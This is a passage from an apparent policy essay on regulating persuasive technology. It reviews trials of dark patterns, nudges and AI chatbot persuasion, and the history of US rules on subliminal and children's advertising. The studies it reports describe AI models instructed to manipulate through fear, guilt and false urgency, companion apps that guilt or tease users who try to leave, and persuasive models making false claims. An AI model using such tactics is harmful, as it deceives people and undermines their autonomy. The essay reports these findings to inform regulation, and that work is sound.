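The same kind of knowledge would make trials of persuasive technology cheaper. In the checkout example, the rise from 10% to 12% could mean that the design affects everyone slightly, or that it has no effect on nine tenths of customers and raises harmful choices from 10% to 30% among the rest. Suppose a psychologist suspects that the design works by rushing people, and therefore predicts that it will mostly harm customers reading in a second language. If those customers are the affected tenth, a trial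 with about 60 of them in each arm could detect the effect. Without such a theory, the regulator could search through dozens of groups of customers for one that looked badly affected, but some would look that way by chance.

Knowing the cause also helps regulators when a company changes its design. A ban on countdown timers should also cover "only two left" banners if the timers work through fear of missing out, but perhaps not if they only hurry people who had already decided to buy. Regulators can identify a cause without fully understanding the psychology. In the 1937 sulfanilamide poisonings, the poison was the solvent, so doctors did not have to give up the drug itself, which was saving lives. An experiment that switches autoplay, notifications and personalised ranking on and off separately could show which part of a feed causes harm.

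Explanations can also be wrong. Cade tried lithium because he suspected that excess uric acid was related to mania, a theory that psychiatrists later dropped. The subliminal advertising scare rested on a plausible story without good evidence. A regulator who has to choose should therefore give more weight to a sound trial, even if nobody can explain its result, than to a convincing explanation that hasn't been tested.

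Knowing how a treatment works matters most when a trial is impossible. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on treatments for diseases too rare to provide enough patients for an ordinary trial. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) that the agency kept the legal standard but set out other ways for companies to meet it, including with evidence about how the treatment works. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies* that the proposal covers specific genetic conditions with known biological causes.

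A company might ask for similar treatment for an AI companion that adapts so closely to each user that no two people receive the same product. But psychologists cannot trace a change of mind to its cause as reliably as geneticists can trace some diseases to a faulty gene. And if the companion has a million users, the company has enough people to run a trial.

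## How much persuasive technology changes beliefs and behaviour

Researchers have already run many trials of persuasive technology, mostly on paid volunteers online, and the measured effects vary enormously. An obstructive sign-up form nearly quadrupled the share of people who accepted a subscription. The average government nudge changed the behaviour of about one person in seventy. Chatbots shifted political opinions by ten points or more on a 100-point scale in a quarter of an hour, but most of the shift had faded when researchers checked again months later.

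### Dark patterns

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested interfaces on large, census-matched samples of American adults. In their first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers pretended to calculate a score and told every participant that they were unusually concerned about privacy. Participants were then told that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee unless they cancelled.

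A control group saw a screen without dark patterns. A second group, shown mild dark patterns, could choose "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and anyone who chose "Other options" could refuse the plan only by stating that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. A third group, shown aggressive dark patterns, also had to get through up to three screens of information with ten-second countdowns. On the final prompt, clicking "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

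Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator. In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild dark patterns and 42% of those who saw the aggressive ones. The last figure falls to 37% if people who gave up and left are counted as refusals. Because these effects are large, a regulator would need only about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 26%.

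The second experiment had 3,777 participants and tested more tricks, separately and in combination. Price made little difference. At $8.99 a month, 19.8% of people accepted, compared with 17.3% at $38.99, a gap that could be due to chance. One trick was to ask people whether they would prefer not to decline the plan. A third of those asked answered yes, which meant accepting, and half of these people did not realise they had accepted.

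Among people shown aggressive dark patterns, 11% quit the survey and about 13% expressed anger, compared with 6% of the control group. Mild dark patterns had no measurable effect on mood, so a company that doubles its sign-ups with one has little reason to fear that customers will punish it.

Less educated people were easier to influence. In the second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a degree. A regulator who looked only at the final figures would miss this larger effect, because the less educated group still accepted less often.

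Nobody in these experiments paid for the plan, because the researchers explained the deception at the end. Nearly three quarters of participants in the second experiment said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks this greatly overstates how many would actually cancel. Still, the experiments give much better evidence about sign-ups than about how much money people would have lost.

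### Nudges in journals and in government

Dark patterns draw on the same psychology as nudges, which are small changes in wording or layout that steer people without forbidding anything. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units" (teams that apply behavioural science to government services). It compared these with trials in academic journals.

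In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. DellaVigna and Linos found an average of 1.4 points in trials run by nudge units. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials.

Suppose a nudge really raises sign-ups from 10% to 12%, and many researchers each test it on 200 people per group. At that sample size, a result is statistically significant only if the measured difference is about six points or more. If journals publish only the significant results, every published trial will overstate the effect at least threefold, even if all the researchers were honest.

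If selective publication explains 70% of the 7.3-point gap, the academic trials would have averaged roughly 3.6 points without it. Most of the remaining difference comes from the kinds of nudge that governments used and the subjects they used them on. Nudges therefore still work on average when tested at scale, but a legislator who relied on the journals would expect about six times the effect that the nudge units achieved. The smaller effect can still matter, because an extra 1.4% of 23 million people is 322,000 people.

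The figures for dark patterns may also shrink when someone measures them in real shops, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller drop. Luguri and Strahilevitz registered the plan for their first experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Dark patterns are also a stronger treatment. People can throw away a letter from a tax office, but they have to get past an obstructive screen to continue what they were doing.

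### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested several theories of persuasion against each other in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The AI models argued a position on one of 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political view out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

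Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The models also received one of eight instructions at random. Opinions moved by 8.3 points under the basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points under the instruction to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques with a good reputation in political psychology did significantly worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and an exchange of personal experiences.

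Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some had also learned from data on people's age, gender, party and so on. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added as much as one point.

The result from Hackenburg and colleagues weakens the case that microtargeting is the main danger, but it does not settle the matter. They measured how much personal data adds to persuasion in a live conversation, where a model without such data can still read what a user types and answer her particular objection. The data might add more to an advertisement, which cannot reply. They also gave the models far less data than the years of searches and purchases that Calo had in mind.

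Training made a bigger difference. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would change the user's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For freely available models, this added 2.3 points. With this help, a small model that could run on a laptop became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A law that covered only the biggest AI developers would miss such a system. Its builder, like Calo's jewellery seller, would not need to know why its methods worked.

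The most persuasive versions all made many factual claims, and each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information.

Making false claims does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. An honest model could probably persuade people about as well. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore have a low *C* for persuaders in the earlier cost-benefit sum, but it would not do much to weaken them.

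Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, the instruction seemed to help models from Anthropic and xAI but hurt OpenAI's. GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20.4 percentage points when told simply to persuade, and by 11 points when told to use information. In the transcripts, sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as urging someone to ring their state representative, had the strongest association. This is a correlation, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone it is already persuading.

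Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign advertising, using both to argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. Some of the chatbots' lead may reflect extra time, because the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot.

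### Why AI beats expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders the same time and medium as the AI. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or the AI. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, in points out of 100, compared with a non-political chat.

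| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. It normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

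The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The restriction also changed the length and timing of its messages, so it does not prove that the claims were what persuaded people. But groups of humans who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

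This fits the 2025 results better than those of Chen and colleagues. One possible explanation is that newer models already supply plenty of facts, so telling them to do so mainly makes them worse at everything else. If so, supplying many claims would still be the most effective way to change opinions, but the instruction would no longer be a good way to make models do it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

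In September 2026, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the same political issues again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, nothing measurable would have remained after ten months. Most of the fading therefore seems to happen early, and then a small part of the effect can last, though the two sets of experiments used different models and issues.

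### From opinions to actions

Changed opinions matter more to legislators when people act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To be counted as signing, participants had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A seven-minute conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

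Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the methods that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Both figures are weaker evidence against a link than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. The correlations also compare methods rather than people, so they do not show whether someone who changes her mind becomes more likely to sign.

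Of the strategies tested, supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot can therefore get supporters to act without changing anyone's mind, and a regulator who measured only opinions would miss this effect.

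Facts may work better when they concern the action itself. In the last of the experiments on expert humans, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence. The AI, instructed to explain what a donation achieves, increased it by 21 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

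### When an AI is told to manipulate

Most of these experiments did not separate manipulation from honest persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to do so. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with the company's Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

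In the conversations about policy, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to do so, and in 8.8% without such instructions. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to what people believed or did about policy. The instructions did help the model strengthen people's existing views about investments and reverse their preferences about supplements. But the model did equally well without them at reversing views about investments and at getting people to stake part of a bonus on their decision.

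Some tactics may backfire. Participants were persuaded less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. But Akbulut and colleagues did not assign individual tactics at random. A model might appeal to guilt because its arguments are already failing, which would make guilt look useless even if it helped a little.

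Results from one setting did not carry over well to another, so a company that tested its chatbot only on Americans discussing politics would have learned little about how it influences Indians choosing a supplement. The model easily outperformed the cards on investments but often did not on health, perhaps because the health cards were written as reviews and were unusually convincing. Indian participants differed from British and American ones on almost every measure.

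### Companion apps and the goodbye

Hidden weaknesses seem to matter more when the aim is to keep someone using a product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Another AI played the user and sent each app 200 farewells after short conversations. Five apps replied manipulatively 37.4% of the time on average, for example by complaining that the user was leaving too soon or hinting at something the user would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did.

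Researchers tested manipulative replies to users' goodbyes on 1,161 American adults who had just chatted with an experimental AI companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds. Guilt, pressure and a pretended grab at the user's arm kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

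An extra 80 seconds does little harm, and users spent some of it asking what the chatbot had to say and reading the answer. If this happened every day, it would add up to about eight hours a year. But people might also learn to ignore the trick, and nobody has followed users for long enough to find out.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked what they thought of the app. People were much more inclined to stop using the app if the reply pretended to grab them or pleaded with them not to leave. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, had no such effect. Like the mild dark patterns, it did little damage to its maker's reputation, so competition is unlikely to remove it.

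### What a rule about exploited weaknesses would catch

A law against exploiting psychological weaknesses would suit the products that most resemble a checkout screen. Obstruction and trick questions change what people sign up for, and false hints about what they will miss if they leave keep them in an app. In each case, a trial can measure the effect on behaviour, and the company gets something the customer was trying to refuse.

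The same law could miss much of what makes a political chatbot effective. A model that answers every doubt with a dozen relevant facts need not exploit any weakness, as most people understand the word. Arguably it does, because nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, and people may take a long list of reasons as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether the claims worked in this way or because one of them happened to suit the listener. In the first case the chatbot overwhelms people's judgment, while in the second it helps them find a reason they accept, as a good teacher does.

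A rule on personal data may be worth having for privacy's sake, but based on the 2025 figures, it would reduce a chatbot's effect on opinions by less than half a point. Making the AI reply at human speed and length reduced the effect by 4.2 points, though requiring this would also make an honest assistant tiresome to use. A duty to be accurate is easier to defend, because about 30% of the claims were false in the most persuasive configurations of the 2025 experiments, and false claims are hard for users to spot. Such a duty would not stop a chatbot from choosing only the true facts that help its side.

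### Elections, long relationships and vulnerable people

The hardest part of persuading voters in an election is getting them to listen. In the 2026 midterm campaign, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot's text messages. If each of them moved as much as the paid participants in the experiments on expert humans, by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points months later, the average shift across everyone contacted would be 0.22 points at first and 0.03 points months later. Real campaigns also face opponents who argue back, and none of these experiments measured votes. This calculation does not apply to AI assistants, which people open by choice.

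We also can't infer much about a long relationship from one chat with a stranger. The longest conversations in the companion experiments lasted 15 minutes before the farewell. The tricks worked just as well after five minutes, but both lengths may be too short for attachment to matter. The political experiments didn't test whether ten conversations on one subject have ten times the lasting effect of one, or whether people get bored and stop listening after a few. Barnes's forecast about AI companions depends on the answer. Her comparison with friends and partners is also a reason to doubt the forecast, because AI has so far been more persuasive only than human strangers, and people may trust a friend's word over any number of facts.

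The people a regulator worries about most are the hardest to study. Researchers are not allowed to set out to harm anyone, which is why Akbulut and colleagues used imaginary supplements and small bonuses. They did not test companionship or mental health. An average can also hide a vulnerable minority. If personal data had no effect on 98% of people and moved the other 2% by 21.5 points, the average effect would be only 0.43 points, the same as in the 2025 experiments. There is no sign of such a group in those experiments, but a company could look for one in its own user records, which already include people in crisis.

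## Whether an imperfect law is better than none

A law against exploiting psychological weaknesses would cover many deceptive checkout screens but not most of what makes a chatbot persuasive. Some people take gaps like this as a reason to pass no law. In the comments at Schneier on Security, one reader predicted that politicians who could not buy advertisements would hire public relations firms instead. Another answered that hiring a hit man does not get anyone out of a murder charge, and that people can still be punished if the money can be traced.

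The second reader is right in general that a law's failure to catch everything is not in itself an objection to it. Laws against fraud and drunk driving also miss many offenders, and legislators respond by amending them. An opponent of a partial rule has to show that it would do too little good to justify its burdens, or that it would make things worse.

### Small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote the best-known defence of making policy this way. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959), he imagines an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could pick one main goal, such as stable prices, and compare a few familiar options, predicting their effects from what happened when governments took similar small steps before. He would expect only partial success, and would repeat the process as conditions changed and his predictions improved. The alternative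 would be to rank everything society values, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices, and work out which one achieved the most. Lindblom thought this was impossible for complex problems.

A legislature that followed Lindblom might ban fake countdown timers this year without first agreeing on a theory of manipulation. It could then see whether complaints and refunds fell before deciding what to do about "only two left" banners.

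Regulating in small steps works better for checkout screens than for hidden political influence because it depends on somebody noticing the results. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom argued that every important interest has a watchdog, so bargaining among them can protect more of what a society values than one planner could. Consumer groups speak for shoppers who pay for subscriptions they never wanted. But people who don't notice that a feed has changed their opinions won't know to complain, and officials may take their silence as a sign that the law is working.

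*Incrementalism*, a later assessment, concludes that Lindblom's approach has almost disappeared as a coherent strategy, but that its main rules of thumb are thriving in many applied fields.

### Comparing real laws with real markets

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the habit of comparing real institutions with ideal ones, which he called the "nirvana approach". His target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets would invest too little in invention and concluded that the government or another nonprofit body would have to pay for research. Demsetz replied that studying only the market could not show whether the government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this mistake to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and then gives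 the prize to the second.

Both sides of the debate over persuasive technology can make the mistake of comparing a real option with an ideal one. An opponent who rejects a ban on fake timers because sellers will find other tricks is comparing the ban with a perfect rule, when the real alternative is a market that has both the timers and the other tricks. A supporter who describes a manipulative feed and concludes that regulators should fix it has not examined how well the regulators would do. They may have few inspectors and a budget that companies can persuade Congress to cut. They may also be timid. Demsetz noted that politicians put off improvements to the postal service because layoffs might cost them votes.

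Demsetz also pointed out that miners leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. An agency that pursues the fifty largest sellers and ignores thousands of small ones may likewise be spending its money well. But the same reasoning also weakens some criticism of the market, since removing a few kinds of manipulation may cost more than their victims lose.

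He also described the error of assuming that people could be different. Supporters of a disclosure law make this error when they count on shoppers to read the disclosures.

### How a weak law can do harm

People who believe the government has dealt with manipulation may stop watching for it. A weak rule can also help companies resist a stronger one, because they can say the law already covers the problem.

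Companies may also switch to methods that the rule does not cover. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, acceptance was 42% with aggressive dark patterns, 26% with mild ones and 11% with neither. If a ban on aggressive designs made every seller switch to mild ones, acceptance would fall by 16 percentage points, about half of the 31 points that eliminating both would achieve. Customers would still be better off, since the ban would backfire only if the replacement did more damage than the original. However, because the mild designs did not noticeably annoy people, the remaining harm would probably produce fewer complaints and less pressure to extend the ban.

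A rule can also stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it, or take up time and goodwill that legislators needed for something more important. Three American cases show how often these problems occur.

### Subliminal advertising

In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coke" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey every five seconds during films, too briefly for anyone to notice. According to Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares*, he said this raised popcorn sales by 58% and cola sales by 18% over six weeks. He released few details, and nobody has been able to reproduce the result. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* recounts that he admitted in a 1962 interview that he had collected too little data to mean anything. By later accounts, he eventually confessed that he had made the results up.

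The first official response was mild. William Dawson, a congressman from Utah, warned that the technique could help maintain a totalitarian government. He pressed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, to stop it, but the FCC only advised stations to use "caution". In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated his machine to members of Congress and the FCC's chairman, and one senator joked that he wanted a hot dog. Two bills to ban the technique died in committee.

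Broadcasters wrote a ban on subliminal messages into their industry code in 1958. But Harry Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s, reports that the code had no means of enforcement and that the broadcasters' association never looked for violations. Schiller believed that hidden messages were everywhere and very powerful, so the note is less reliable on the psychology than on the law.

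The issue returned at Christmas 1973, when a television commercial for a game called Husker-Du included the hidden words "GET IT". In January 1974 the FCC announced that such broadcasts were against the public interest "whether effective or not", because they were meant to deceive.

Schneier and Wanless overstated the law when they wrote that the FCC and the FTC had declared subliminal advertising illegal. The FCC issued a public notice, which lacked the authority of a rule and concerned only broadcasters. In *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, the 4A's, an advertising trade body, says that the United States never ruled the technique illegal, although a station that knowingly broadcast it might have trouble renewing its licence. The FTC had no specific rule either. One of its lawyers told Schiller in 1981 that the general law on unfair and deceptive practices applied, but that the agency would need proof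 that somebody had used the technique on purpose and that it had significantly affected commerce.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms went further and proposed a ban on subliminal techniques in alcohol advertisements. Most of the brewers and advertisers who responded objected that the technique did not exist, or that the FCC, the FTC or the industry's own code already prohibited it. At a hearing in 1981, an advertising executive testified that he knew of nobody who checked commercials for hidden messages, because the industry was confident that there were none. Opponents had thus used a vague notice and an unenforced code to argue against a real rule. The bureau adopted the ban anyway in 1984, so the clearest federal prohibition of subliminal advertising covers only alcohol.

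Other countries were stricter. Schiller lists Britain, Canada and Belgium among those that prohibited the technique, and Esquire Middle East's *How those dastardly ad types get you* adds Australia. Britain's current law applies to broadcasters and covers any technique that influences viewers' minds without their being fully aware of it.

The FCC had a chance to use its policy in 2000, when the word "RATS" appeared for a split second in a Republican commercial attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan. The commercial ran more than 4,000 times, according to the University of Michigan's *The FCC's viewpoint on "subliminal techniques" in radio and TV*, and the agency wrote to 217 stations to ask what they had known. CBS News reported that the FCC quoted the 1974 notice in its letter but said it had reached no decision about the commercial. The federal broadcasting regulations reproduced in FindLaw's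 *Subliminal perception* (2025) still only refer readers to that notice and a 1977 bulletin.

This case supports early limits less than it first seems to. The invisible messages did not work, so banning them prevented very little. The bans also did little damage, because hardly anyone had a legitimate use for such messages. But they may have distracted officials from methods that advertisers were actually using. Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*, published in the same year as Vicary's announcement, described how some of the largest advertisers were using psychological research to sell goods, while Congress spent its time on invisible messages.

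### Advertising to children

The fear of subliminal advertising had one lasting effect, which was to give the FTC a precedent. Tracy Westen, who ran the agency's case on children's television, explains the reasoning in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006): if an advertisement deceives adults by bypassing their mental defences, one aimed at a child who does not know what advertising is must be deceptive too.

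This time the evidence was much better. The FTC knew that children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, around 7,000 of them for sugary products. Psychologists reported that some very young children thought the characters lived inside the television set.

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand its purpose. For older children, it proposed to ban advertisements for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth and to make advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages.

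Industry raised $16 million to fight the plan, equal to a quarter of the agency's budget. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy companies joined in, along with broadcasters and wheat farmers. So did cigarette companies, which did not advertise to children but expected to be regulated next. The *Washington Post*, normally friendly to the agency, said the proposal would turn the agency into "a great national nanny".

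In 1980 Congress briefly shut the FTC down by letting its funding lapse. It also prohibited the agency from basing any rule in the children's case on a finding that the advertising was unfair. Unfairness was the proposal's main legal ground, which Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, had already criticised for having few precedents. The agency could still argue that the advertisements were deceptive. But the damage extended beyond children's television, as Congress also cut the agency's authority over funeral homes, insurance and product standards, according to Riegel (1981) in *The FTC in the 1980's*. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, reports that Congress was unwilling to reauthorise the agency for more than a decade.

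By the time the FTC closed the case in 1981, a new president had appointed a chairman who opposed it. Westen says politics was the main reason for the closure, but the staff had also run into real problems. They had received more than 60,000 pages of comments and concluded that children aged six and under could not understand what advertising was for, but they still could not write a workable rule.

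The ban was hard to target because young children watch television with everyone else. If it had covered programmes where children aged two to six made up at least 50% of the audience, or even 30%, it would have affected only one network programme, the highly regarded *Captain Kangaroo*. A threshold of 20% would have covered 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings. But young children did only 13% of their viewing on weekend mornings, and about 80% of the audience for those programmes was older. The staff also considered a ban in programmes aimed at young children, but the programme most popular with young children was *I Love Lucy*, which was not aimed at them.

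Sugar was no easier to define. Dried fruit sticks to the teeth, while soft drinks wash past them, so a ban based on tooth decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins but allowed those for soft drinks. The staff also could not show that soft drink advertisements had a lasting effect on what children believed about nutrition.

Westen still thinks that the advertisements deceived young children, but he regrets putting all the remedies into one case, which united every possible opponent, and thinks it would have been better to take them one at a time. Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote his account, thinks the proposal was too broad. He points to narrower rules that lasted, which dealt with problems parents could do little about themselves. A 1992 rule prohibits advertising premium-rate telephone numbers to children under 12, and a 1999 rule requires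 websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

These rules support Lindblom's view, as does the Children's Television Act of 1990, which limited the minutes of advertising in children's programmes but didn't ban it. In each case Congress had first passed a specific law, so the regulators had political backing that the FTC lacked in 1978. The FTC's children's case also shows that political will can run out, but it ran out there because the proposal was ambitious.

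### Time to change one's mind

The FTC had more success with doorstep selling. A rule it adopted in 1972, which took effect in 1974, gives buyers three business days to cancel most sales of $25 or more made in their homes. Sellers must tell buyers about this right and give them a cancellation form. The agency had many complaints about salespeople who used lies and pressure, and it did not need to know which psychological weakness they exploited. The rule also let honest sellers keep selling door to door.

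Few buyers seem to use cooling-off periods. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that had to offer them and found that customers rarely cancelled. In the subtitle, he calls the result "illusory consumer protection".

The rule may still work even if few buyers use it, because it can also deter sellers. Suppose buyers used to regret 20 of every 100 doorstep sales, and two buyers cancel once the rule is in place. If sellers behave as before, the rule has prevented two bad sales. But if the worst sellers have given up because they expect cancellations, and ten of the bad sales no longer happen, the rule has prevented twelve with the same number of cancellations.

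To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without the rule, or ask buyers later whether they regretted their purchases. Some buyers may also be too embarrassed to cancel, or may forget. The record of cooling-off periods supports Strahilevitz's suspicion that far fewer participants would have cancelled the data protection plan than said they would.

The rule on doorstep sales is good evidence that a government can regulate sales pressure without a theory of how the pressure works, but weaker evidence that buyers benefit. A three-day cooling-off period also helps only people who regret a decision within that time and can undo it.

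### Expiry dates and reviews

Legislators can reduce the risk that a weak rule will stay in force after the evidence for it has weakened by giving it an expiry date. Supporters then have to win a second vote to keep the rule, which would otherwise continue by default. This suits a rule that began as a guess. But it also gives companies a reason to withhold their data until the rule expires. A legislature could counter this by letting the rule lapse only for companies that have handed over the data.

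Expiry dates do not always make legislators reconsider a law. In 2001 Congress attached them to sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made fourteen of these permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020, after several extensions. Legislators find surveillance unusually hard to revisit after a terrorist attack, so they might review a rule on autoplay more fairly.

The alternative is to keep a rule in force but require regular reviews. The FTC aims to review each of its rules about every ten years, but this process is slow. Inflation had eroded the $25 threshold in its cooling-off rule for four decades before the FTC raised it in 2015 to $130 for sales at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, and it kept the $25 threshold for sales at home. Persuasive designs change much faster than doorstep selling, so a review every two years would suit them better.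 Reviewers also need the power to change the rule, which is one attraction of the European Union's updatable list of banned designs.

Repeated reviews can change what companies do even when the rule is voluntary. Beales describes how the alcohol industry promised not to advertise where people under 21 made up half or more of the audience. In 1999 the FTC found that only half the companies were keeping the promise. It recommended stronger enforcement, and by its next study in 2003 compliance had reached 99%. The industry then tightened the limit to 30%. The FTC also published five reports between 2000 and 2004 on the marketing of violent entertainment to children. Film and video game companies improved more after these reports than music companies.

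Some companies may behave well only while they think a regulator is watching. In *Agency Urged To Regulate Children's TV* (1982), Heard reports that the head of Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, complained that the networks were "backsliding" on children's programmes because they believed the FCC had lost interest.

Even perfect compliance does not show that a rule protects anyone. Beales notes that limits based on audience percentages miss many of the programmes that reach the most young people, because adults like those programmes too. Reviewers of a ban on dark patterns could make the same mistake if they counted the sites that had removed their timers without checking whether fewer customers regretted their purchases.

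Reviewers also need a comparison group. In 1978, 26% of American children aged 6 to 17 had no cavities in their permanent teeth. Two decades later the figure was 55%, even though the FTC had never restricted advertisements for sugary food. Beales attributes the improvement to better dental care and fluoride in the water, among other causes. If the FTC had imposed its proposed ban, reviewers who looked only at children's teeth would probably have credited the ban.

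## Whether manipulation can be defined well enough to prohibit

Philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is, but legislators have found three ways to regulate it without an agreed definition. They can ban manipulation in general terms and leave officials and courts to decide what counts. They can publish a list of practices that are always illegal. Or they can leave the law as it is and let an agency sue companies one at a time under older statutes.

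The choice between a precise rule and a broad standard depends partly on cost. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make more sense when the conduct is common. Suppose a blacklist entry takes officials 50 hours to draft and 1 hour per case to apply, while a broad standard takes 5 hours to draft and 10 per case. After five cases each has taken 55 hours, and from the sixth case on the blacklist entry takes less time overall. Fake countdown timers are common enough to belong on a blacklist, but a trick that a single company invented last month may not be.

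### The AI Act's general ban

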